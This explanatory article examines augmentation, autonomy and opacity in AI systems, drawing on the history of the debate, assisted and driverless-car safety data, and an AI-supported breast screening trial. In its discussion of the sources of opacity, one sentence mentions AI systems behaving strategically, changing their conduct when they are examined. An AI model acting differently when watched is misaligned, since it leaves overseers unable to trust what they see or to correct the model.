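# Augmentation versus opacity: how much autonomy to accept from AI systems that people cannot inspect

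## Augmentation, autonomy and opacity: the terms and the dispute

People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a machine should do without them, and how well they need to understand its workings before they rely on it. One side holds that AI should extend what people can do and stay open to their inspection. The other accepts systems that act alone, by processes nobody can follow, if the results are good enough. The main arguments date from 1960, when the dispute was about machines that proved geometry theorems and played checkers. It has since spread to cars, hospitals, courts, welfare offices, weapons and software development.

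Trials can settle part of the dispute by measuring how often a system errs and how often people err at the same task. But measurement cannot determine who ought to answer for an error, or whether someone who is denied a loan ought to be told why.

### The terms

Augmentation is the use of a machine to extend what a person can do while the person still makes the judgment. A spelling checker that underlines a doubtful word augments the writer, who decides whether the word is wrong. Automation transfers the task itself to the machine, as with a dishwasher. The same phone can augment a writer by suggesting the next word and automate correction by silently replacing a typed one.

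A system's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and acts without a person's approval at the time. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route around the furniture has some autonomy. A dishwasher automates the whole job but has hardly any, because it runs a fixed cycle.

Opacity is the extent to which the people concerned cannot find out how a system reached its output. A bank customer who receives only a credit score faces an opaque system, even if an analyst at the bank could quickly work out how the score was calculated. Opacity therefore depends on the observer as well as the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls this feature central and often underappreciated.

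Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear consequences for it. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong tablets is accountable in all these ways. Even a simple automatic device can make it unclear who is accountable. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the published record of a debate, gives the example of an autofocus camera. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had lent his camera to a colleague, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility because he had given no instructions, and assigned part to the colleague as the direct user and part to the manufacturer for a design without proper feedback. Writers on autonomous weapons, where lives are at stake, speak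 of a responsibility gap, and of meaningful human control as the arrangement that would close it.

Autonomy and opacity vary independently, and each of the four combinations exists:

| | People can follow how it works | People cannot follow how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | FilmFinder, a film browser of the 1990s with sliders for length and year | A modern chess engine that a player consults while preparing for a match |
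| **The system acts alone** | A thermostat | A machine-learned spam filter that deletes messages before anyone sees them |

The owner of a thermostat can learn in a minute that it turns on the heating when the temperature falls below the set level. A chess engine may recommend a move whose purpose a grandmaster cannot work out, but it does not move the pieces itself. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), resembled the thermostat because its programs acted on their own, by rules that their owners had chosen. A student selling a second-hand CD would set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9, a deadline of two months and an instruction to hold firm until near the end, and the program then bargained without further approval.

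The distinction matters because fixing one property can leave the other unchanged. Requiring a person to approve every action lowers a system's autonomy but does not make it less opaque. The chess player who approves a move without seeing its point is still taking it on trust. Similarly, publishing all of a system's rules makes it less opaque but does not give anyone time to stop it.

### Where opacity comes from

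Most discussions of the causes of opacity start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, which distinguishes three: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of machine-learned models.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes how developers keep the training data, the training algorithm or the test data inside the organisation. They may do this to protect themselves, but *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes that secrecy also allows deliberate deception. Another source is lack of skill. Reading code takes specialist education, so most of the people a system affects could not understand its code even if they had access to it. The remaining source would persist even if developers published everything and every citizen could program. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue*, attributes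 it to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the demands of human-scale reasoning.

The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Where people lack the skill to understand a system, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education in computational thinking and independent experts to advise those affected. It describes secrecy as likely to persist because companies and governments have clear interests in it. Where the models themselves are opaque, it recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole path from input to output, but warns that they might be less accurate.

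*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues, more hopefully, that giving systems the ability to explain themselves can address both the lack of skill and the mismatch. That conclusion seems premature for the mismatch, because an after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method and may not reflect what the model computed. When it doesn't, the reader feels informed even though the model is as opaque as before.

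Later writers have revised Burrell's list. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), which is about data protection, separates "shallow" opacity, which concerns power structures, from "standard" opacity, which concerns processing methods. It adds a "deep" kind, which concerns what information the data contain once new methods or more data become available. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the scheme to AI governance and adds further sources of opacity, including strategic behaviour by the system under scrutiny. Burrell's list does not cover strategic behaviour because it assumes a machine that is hard to understand but does not change its conduct in response to being examined.

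Even an expert with full access cannot simply read a model the way a programmer can read a conventional program. A programmer wrote each line of a conventional program for a purpose, such as refusing a loan if the applicant's income is below a certain figure. Another programmer can find that line, ask why that figure was chosen, and change it.

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in an X-ray. The first layer multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The weights are typically random before training. The training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, adjusts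 the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and training produces no record of what each one is for.

Anyone who has the file can print a network's weights and, given enough time, redo the calculations by hand. They would get the same output but understand the reason for it no better, because whatever the network has learned about tumours is spread across many weights that also serve other distinctions. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* makes two claims about this opacity. The first is that even people competent to understand such a system may fail in practice, because it has too many nodes, connections and weights to examine fully. The second is that there will often be opacity in principle, because the system itself forms the model of the patterns in its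 data. The first claim is hard to deny for large networks, but the second is less secure, because researchers may yet find ways to translate parts of a network into terms that people can use.

### The dispute from 1960 to 1997

The case for augmentation began as a complaint about clerical work in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). Licklider logged his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting. On one occasion he spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but the division of labour he drew from it has lasted. People would set the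 goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from incomplete automation. In some large control systems, he observed, operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He did not think the partnership would last for ever. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His argument was therefore that, in the interim, a person with a computer does better than a person without one. It gives no reason for people to keep the judgment after machines judge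 better.

The term "augmentation" comes from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, who set out a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). A version of the text from the following year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defines the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, "gain comprehension to suit his particular needs", and derive solutions. A machine that gave correct answers without improving its user's understanding would meet only part of that aim. On this view, opacity is a defect in the tool even before questions of safety or rights arise.

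Two months after Licklider's paper, *Science* published Wiener's warning about automation, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Its main example was a program that learned checkers. The program scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The program was quite readable by later standards, since a person had chosen the factors. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, nevertheless concluded that with such techniques designers lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

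He allowed that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. Criticism of a machine is useless if it arrives after the machine has done its work, just as a warning is useless to a driver who has already hit the wall. Understanding therefore has to develop in step with performance. On this view, opacity depends on the time available as well as on the person. A system that an expert could explain after six months of study is opaque to an operator who has six seconds to understand it.

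Wiener makes a useful comparison with locomotor ataxia, which can be as disabling as paralysis. A patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because he receives no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator may have a working off-switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing. Oversight requires both the power to intervene and the knowledge of when to use it, and a safeguard that provides only one may be worth little. Wiener also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He wrote that people who cannot interfere in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

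He also doubted that better machines would ease the difficulty. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, shifted the argument from what machines could do to what people should hand over to them. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a teaching summary from the University of St Andrews, he was shocked that people wanted to talk to it in private and that therapists proposed automated therapy. One chapter of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, concerns incomprehensible programs, large hand-written systems that many people have patched over the years until nobody can explain the whole, while institutions go on obeying their output. Rosenberg (1980)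 wrote an MIT thesis on the same problem, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*. This kind of opacity predates machine learning, and a rule aimed only at neural networks would miss it.

Weizenbaum's book objects to using AI in some situations, but does not deny that AI is possible. According to the University of St Andrews' outline, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, it also objects to the "imperialism of instrumental reason" behind such uses, the habit of treating every question as one about means. Weizenbaum's example came from the Vietnam War, when scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing thought a moral objection was not enough and proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. He held that some decisions, including a judge's or a psychiatrist's, demand wisdom and an understanding of human life that a computer does not have. He thought people ought not to delegate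 these decisions, however rarely the machine erred, because it would reach even its correct answers on a basis nobody should accept. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist with an interest in AI, called the book "a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in *Weizenbaum book* (1976).

By 1997 researchers were asking the same question about ordinary software. Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, at two conferences that winter and spring. He defended direct manipulation, an interface style in which users point at visible objects and immediately see the effect of each reversible action. One of his demonstrations plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on treatment. Odd lines of dots appeared, which he first took for a bug. Clicking on them showed that they were drug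 arrests from one county on one day, with all the decisions made together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display, and he argued that users who see the whole picture feel in control and can therefore take responsibility for their decisions.

Maes answered that the screen could no longer show everything users had to deal with. The Web was unstructured and changed constantly, most new users had no training, and overloaded people had to delegate. Her agents were programs that learned a user's habits, took the initiative and kept running while the user did something else. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would leave the repair to a mechanic, so long as the result was more or less satisfactory. This is an early and plain statement of the view that good results are enough.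 The comparison leaves out that a customer who doesn't inspect the repair can still hold the mechanic accountable by asking questions, complaining to the garage or going to court.

Maes also limited her claim, a point that later enthusiasts for agents tend to forget. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she replied that she worked on problems where mistakes, such as a poorly chosen web page, do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman answered the same question by saying that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, when they might need it most.

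Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than they began. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said a good agent requires user understanding and control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table", like those that regulate a car engine, provided that the behaviour users see stays predictable. This was a large concession because it accepted systems whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

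Maes and Shneiderman did not settle who is responsible for what an agent does. In the written statements for their second debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes looked forward to people no longer "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes". On stage, she said that people should take responsibility for their agents and that she saw no problem of responsibility specific to agents. Shneiderman thought there was such a problem, because talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to hold the computer responsible for failures caused by a programmer or an operator.

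### Four positions

This history has produced four positions. They are not mutually exclusive, and a person can sensibly hold one about courts and another about radiology.

Shneiderman still represents the view that AI should only augment human abilities. In 1997 he favoured automation that "amplifies the productivity of users" while preserving their control and responsibility, and he later built a design framework on that idea. The view allows extensive automation as long as a person still makes the judgments.

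Others hold that good outcome evidence, meaning a system's record in trials or in use, is enough to justify trusting it without any knowledge of how it works. The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this view for medicine in 2019, arguing that doctors have long prescribed effective drugs whose mechanism nobody understood.

A different concern is that people are owed reasons when someone uses power over them. Greater accuracy does not supply those reasons. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) therefore counts opacity among the deficits in AI's legitimacy and treats black boxes as a legal and political problem. In law, the demand for reasons takes the form of a claimed right to explanation.

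Finally, some people regard inspection as a condition of safety, because a system that performs well under test may behave differently in circumstances that nobody tested. Wiener's requirement that understanding keep pace with performance is an early form of this view. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued similarly in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, calling it basically unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how such powerful and autonomous systems work.

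## Assisted driving and driverless cars

Two kinds of automated car share American roads. One steers and brakes while a driver watches and stands ready to take over, and the other has nobody at the wheel. So far the evidence suggests that the driverless cars are safer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if human supervision made automation safe. However, researchers have measured the two kinds against different baselines, not against each other on the same roads.

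### How the two kinds of car work

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). At Level 2, called partial automation, the driver switches the system on, usually on a freeway, and sets a speed. Adaptive cruise control holds that speed on a clear road and slows the car behind slower traffic. Lane centring uses a camera to find the lane markings and steers between them. Sensors check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, and trigger a warning if the driver seems inattentive. The system cannot handle many ordinary traffic situations, so the driver has to notice that it is about to go wrong, work out what to do and take over, sometimes within a second or two.

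A Level 4 car needs no human driver as long as it stays within a set area and set weather conditions. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, the software identifies the objects around the car, predicts how each will move, chooses a path and converts it into steering and braking. Machine-learned networks perform much of this processing, so even an engineer may be unable to say why the car classified a particular shape as a cyclist.

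Waymo also employs remote staff. When a car meets something unusual, such as a blocked lane, it can send a request to one of them, who looks at the camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a route. The software keeps control and can reject the suggestion. This is called remote assistance, whereas in remote operation a distant person steers and brakes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that the federal crash database does not separate the two. Waymo reports that an outside auditor found its programme in line with industry practice. The arrangement almost reverses augmentation, because the person supplies information and the machine makes the judgment. It also gives little protection against errors that the software does not recognise, because the car then sends no request.

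### Supervision and attention

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has found little safety benefit from partial automation. The figures from its study of the Nissan Rogue (IIHS, 2024) could easily suggest otherwise. Rogues with automatic emergency braking, collision warning and adaptive cruise control had 54 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without these features. Rogues that also had lane centring had 62 per cent fewer.

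Jessica Cicchino, who ran the study, then analysed fast and slow roads separately. The apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for lane centring. It was also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with lane centring were more likely to have better headlights, so differences between the cars or their owners probably explain the gap. In BMWs she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. She could not tell whether drivers had the systems switched on when they crashed. The cars were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better.

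Emergency braking did have a clear benefit. Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning had a 49 per cent lower rate of front-to-rear crashes. Emergency braking acts without anyone's approval, but only briefly and when a collision is close. The driver controls the car the rest of the time. The best safety evidence for ordinary cars is therefore for a feature that augments the driver, which fits Shneiderman's side of the old debate fairly well.

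Partial automation gives drivers less to do, and their attention drifts. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with lane centring for a month. By the end, the volunteers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Ten people are too few to establish how large the effect is for drivers in general.

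Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained the mechanism decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks. Designers automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave that same operator to do whatever the designers could not automate and to check that the automation works. But laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display well for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. People therefore supervise a system less attentively as it becomes more reliable. Their skills also fade without practice, a problem that radiologists now face too.

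Bainbridge noticed that operators of manual plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver whose lane centring fails on a bend has no time to do this. Bainbridge also saw that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster and better at them than a person, the person cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is Wiener's point about time and applies to drivers too.

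Design can reduce the loss of attention. Some systems stay on when the driver nudges the wheel, while others switch off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems stay on were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a badly positioned trailer. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and the two groups had bought different makes of car. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's argument, since a driver who shares the steering has something to do.

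### Blame after a crash

If a car's design predictably makes drivers inattentive, it is not obvious that the driver alone should be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

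On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the safety operator at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. EV Design & Manufacturing also describes this failure. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself.

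The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

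The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road and did not, so blaming her was not a mistake. But Uber had withdrawn the second operator who used to ride in the car, leaving one person with the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge argues people perform badly, and no criminal court examined that decision.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's partial automation, switched on. He bent down for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*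 (2026), which relays a report from the American site Electrek.

Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in November, with Tesla arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

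McGee was certainly careless, and Tesla stressed at the trial that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. It is harder to say whether a company that sells a system known to lull drivers can disclaim responsibility for their carelessness. The question is simpler for a driverless car, because nobody inside can be blamed and the operating company is the obvious party to hold responsible.

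### The driverless record

Teoh and his co-authors, two of them at IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Comparing the number of reports would have been heavily biased against the driverless cars. Federal rules at the time required companies to report almost any contact. One report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police.

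The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records covering all the companies, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or were not really crashes, and two with unusable descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three settled the case by discussion. 159 incidents met this test. About half of those were "maybe" cases, which the researchers counted to avoid favouring the driverless cars. Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159, and 64 of its incidents happened with no human driver.

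| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it is very weak evidence. Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may partly reflect the comparison area, which included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. The data for both Waymo and human drivers excluded freeways. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice,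 a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above the human one, but the confidence interval is far too wide to support a conclusion.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver in five urban areas through June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo chose the method, but it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

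### Fatal crashes

Deaths are much rarer than dented bumpers, so a record has to be much longer before it reveals anything about them. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, with r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance that the fleet covers m miles without one is e^(−r × m). That chance falls to 5 per cent when r × m reaches 2.996, which gives a handy rule:

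miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ r

A driverless fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That distance is three divided by the human death rate, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the calculation familiar in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

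Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the requirement, but whether they meet it depends on the estimate of the human death rate. The federal estimate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, put the rate for the same period at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which lowers the requirement to 268 million miles.

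The rule also assumes a record with no deaths, which is a larger problem. No driverless car in the IIHS study had a fatal crash, but that study ended in 2024. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In Dallas in 2026 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo and died, as Infobae reports. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's total, so only the San Francisco death counts toward the 271 million miles. The Waymo did not cause that death, but human crash statistics count vehicles regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include it. With one death, the distance needed rises from 273 million to about 431 million miles.

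The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark, because it counts deaths on every kind of road, while the figure for a fleet counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS comparison areas, human drivers had 4,895 fatal involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. To pass on that benchmark, a fleet needs only 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, or 286 million with two. Waymo would pass with one fatal crash but not with two. Its published percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58, but it does not list the fatal ones separately. The result is not settled, since one more fatal crash could reverse it, and Waymo itself says that it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes.

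Even if driverless cars passed the test, that would show only that they are no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or about 8.7 billion miles of driving if deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026.

### Objections to the record

Critics object that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and people in old cars without emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car "safe", but consider it legitimate to compare the cars with how people actually drive. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer crashes. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter one, but nobody records how many miles such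 drivers cover. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, addresses the objection about old cars by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models alone. Bodily injury claims were 90 per cent lower for Waymo's cars than for recent models, and 92 per cent lower than for cars of all ages.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together with the different boundaries they produce a fivefold gap. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but 47 per cent below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is harsh on Waymo, whose count also includes minor injuries that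 people might never report.

Empty cars are another complication, because a crash involving one can injure fewer people. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty Waymos. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag fired are also down by 82 per cent. The effect of empty cars therefore seems too small to overturn the result.

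Software updates further complicate the statistics. Waymo pools the miles from every version it has released, although more than four-fifths of those miles were driven after the IIHS study period. It argues that separating them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers routinely pool data for other safety features. For confidence in a new version, it relies on a "safety case", a structured argument based on tests and simulations that it completes before release. Waymo's reply is sensible, but the company is conceding that trust in each new version rests on something other than that version's crash record.

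Thousands of Waymos run the same software, so a fault can affect them all at once, whereas one driver falling asleep does not make others do the same. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests for confirmation that the remote staff fell behind, and stalled cars added to the congestion. The calculations for fatal crashes assume independent events, so a rare shared fault could cause enough deaths in one day to cancel out years of good figures. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. An advantage of shared software is that a single update can correct a fault in every car, which is not possible with human drivers.

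Most companies publish no driverless mileage. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Companies with poor records have an incentive to keep their mileage private, so the published evidence may make the industry look safer than it is. The crash reports are also incomplete. Companies write the descriptions, and nearly all of those that the IIHS researchers read contained redactions. Regulators found that Cruise had failed to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers want regulators to require companies to report mileage by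 month and place.

### When a record can stand in for inspection

Waymo's record is a good reason to trust its cars to avoid ordinary crashes on the streets where they already drive, even without understanding the software. These crashes happen often enough to measure their rate, and outside researchers reached the same conclusion as the company by a different method. Inspecting the software could hardly have shown how often the cars crash, because nobody can calculate a crash rate from a network's weights. Waiting for a full explanation would also mean that people go on having crashes that the cars avoid.

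The argument weakens as the harm becomes rarer or the conditions change. A car's record in Phoenix doesn't show that it is safe in a snowy city, and its record before a software update doesn't show whether the update introduced a fault. In those cases the evidence has to come before any harm occurs, from simulations, closed-course tests and whatever engineers can learn about how the system works. Someone outside the company should be able to check that evidence.

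A good average safety record does not explain why a particular crash happened. The investigators in Tempe could say why the car failed because they had its logs and could find out how Uber had set up the software. A regulator could reasonably accept driving software that nobody can fully follow and still require records that let investigators reconstruct each serious crash.

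## AI readers in breast cancer screening

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening supported by an opaque AI model. AI-supported screening did at least as well as ordinary screening, with much less work for radiologists. Random assignment gave the trial a fair comparison group, which studies of driverless cars lack because nobody has randomly assigned people to the cars. The trial is strong evidence that people can sometimes rely on a system they can't inspect. It is weaker evidence of what the radiologists' own review contributed, because a radiologist read every woman's images in both groups.

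### How the score divided the work

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A meta-analysis cited by Lång (2023), the first report from the trial, suggests that the second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is a modest gain for a large amount of work, and radiologists are scarce.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how MASAI changed this routine. A commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. At scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the images. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to read the images themselves before switching on the marks. The program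 added an extra flag to the riskiest 1 per cent or so of examinations, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the flag was obviously a false alarm.

The procedure combined augmentation and automation. The program's marks helped the radiologist, who still decided whether to recall the woman. But the program alone determined whether a second radiologist would read the images, and nobody approved that decision. About 92 per cent of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two because of a score that their doctors could not explain. Outside researchers cannot examine the code because the manufacturer keeps it secret.

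### Cancers found and cancers missed

The trial ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer assigned each examination to a group after a radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know which group they were reading, and they rolled a die before each session to choose it.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening did not detect and that appear before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), three years after the last woman joined.

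| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

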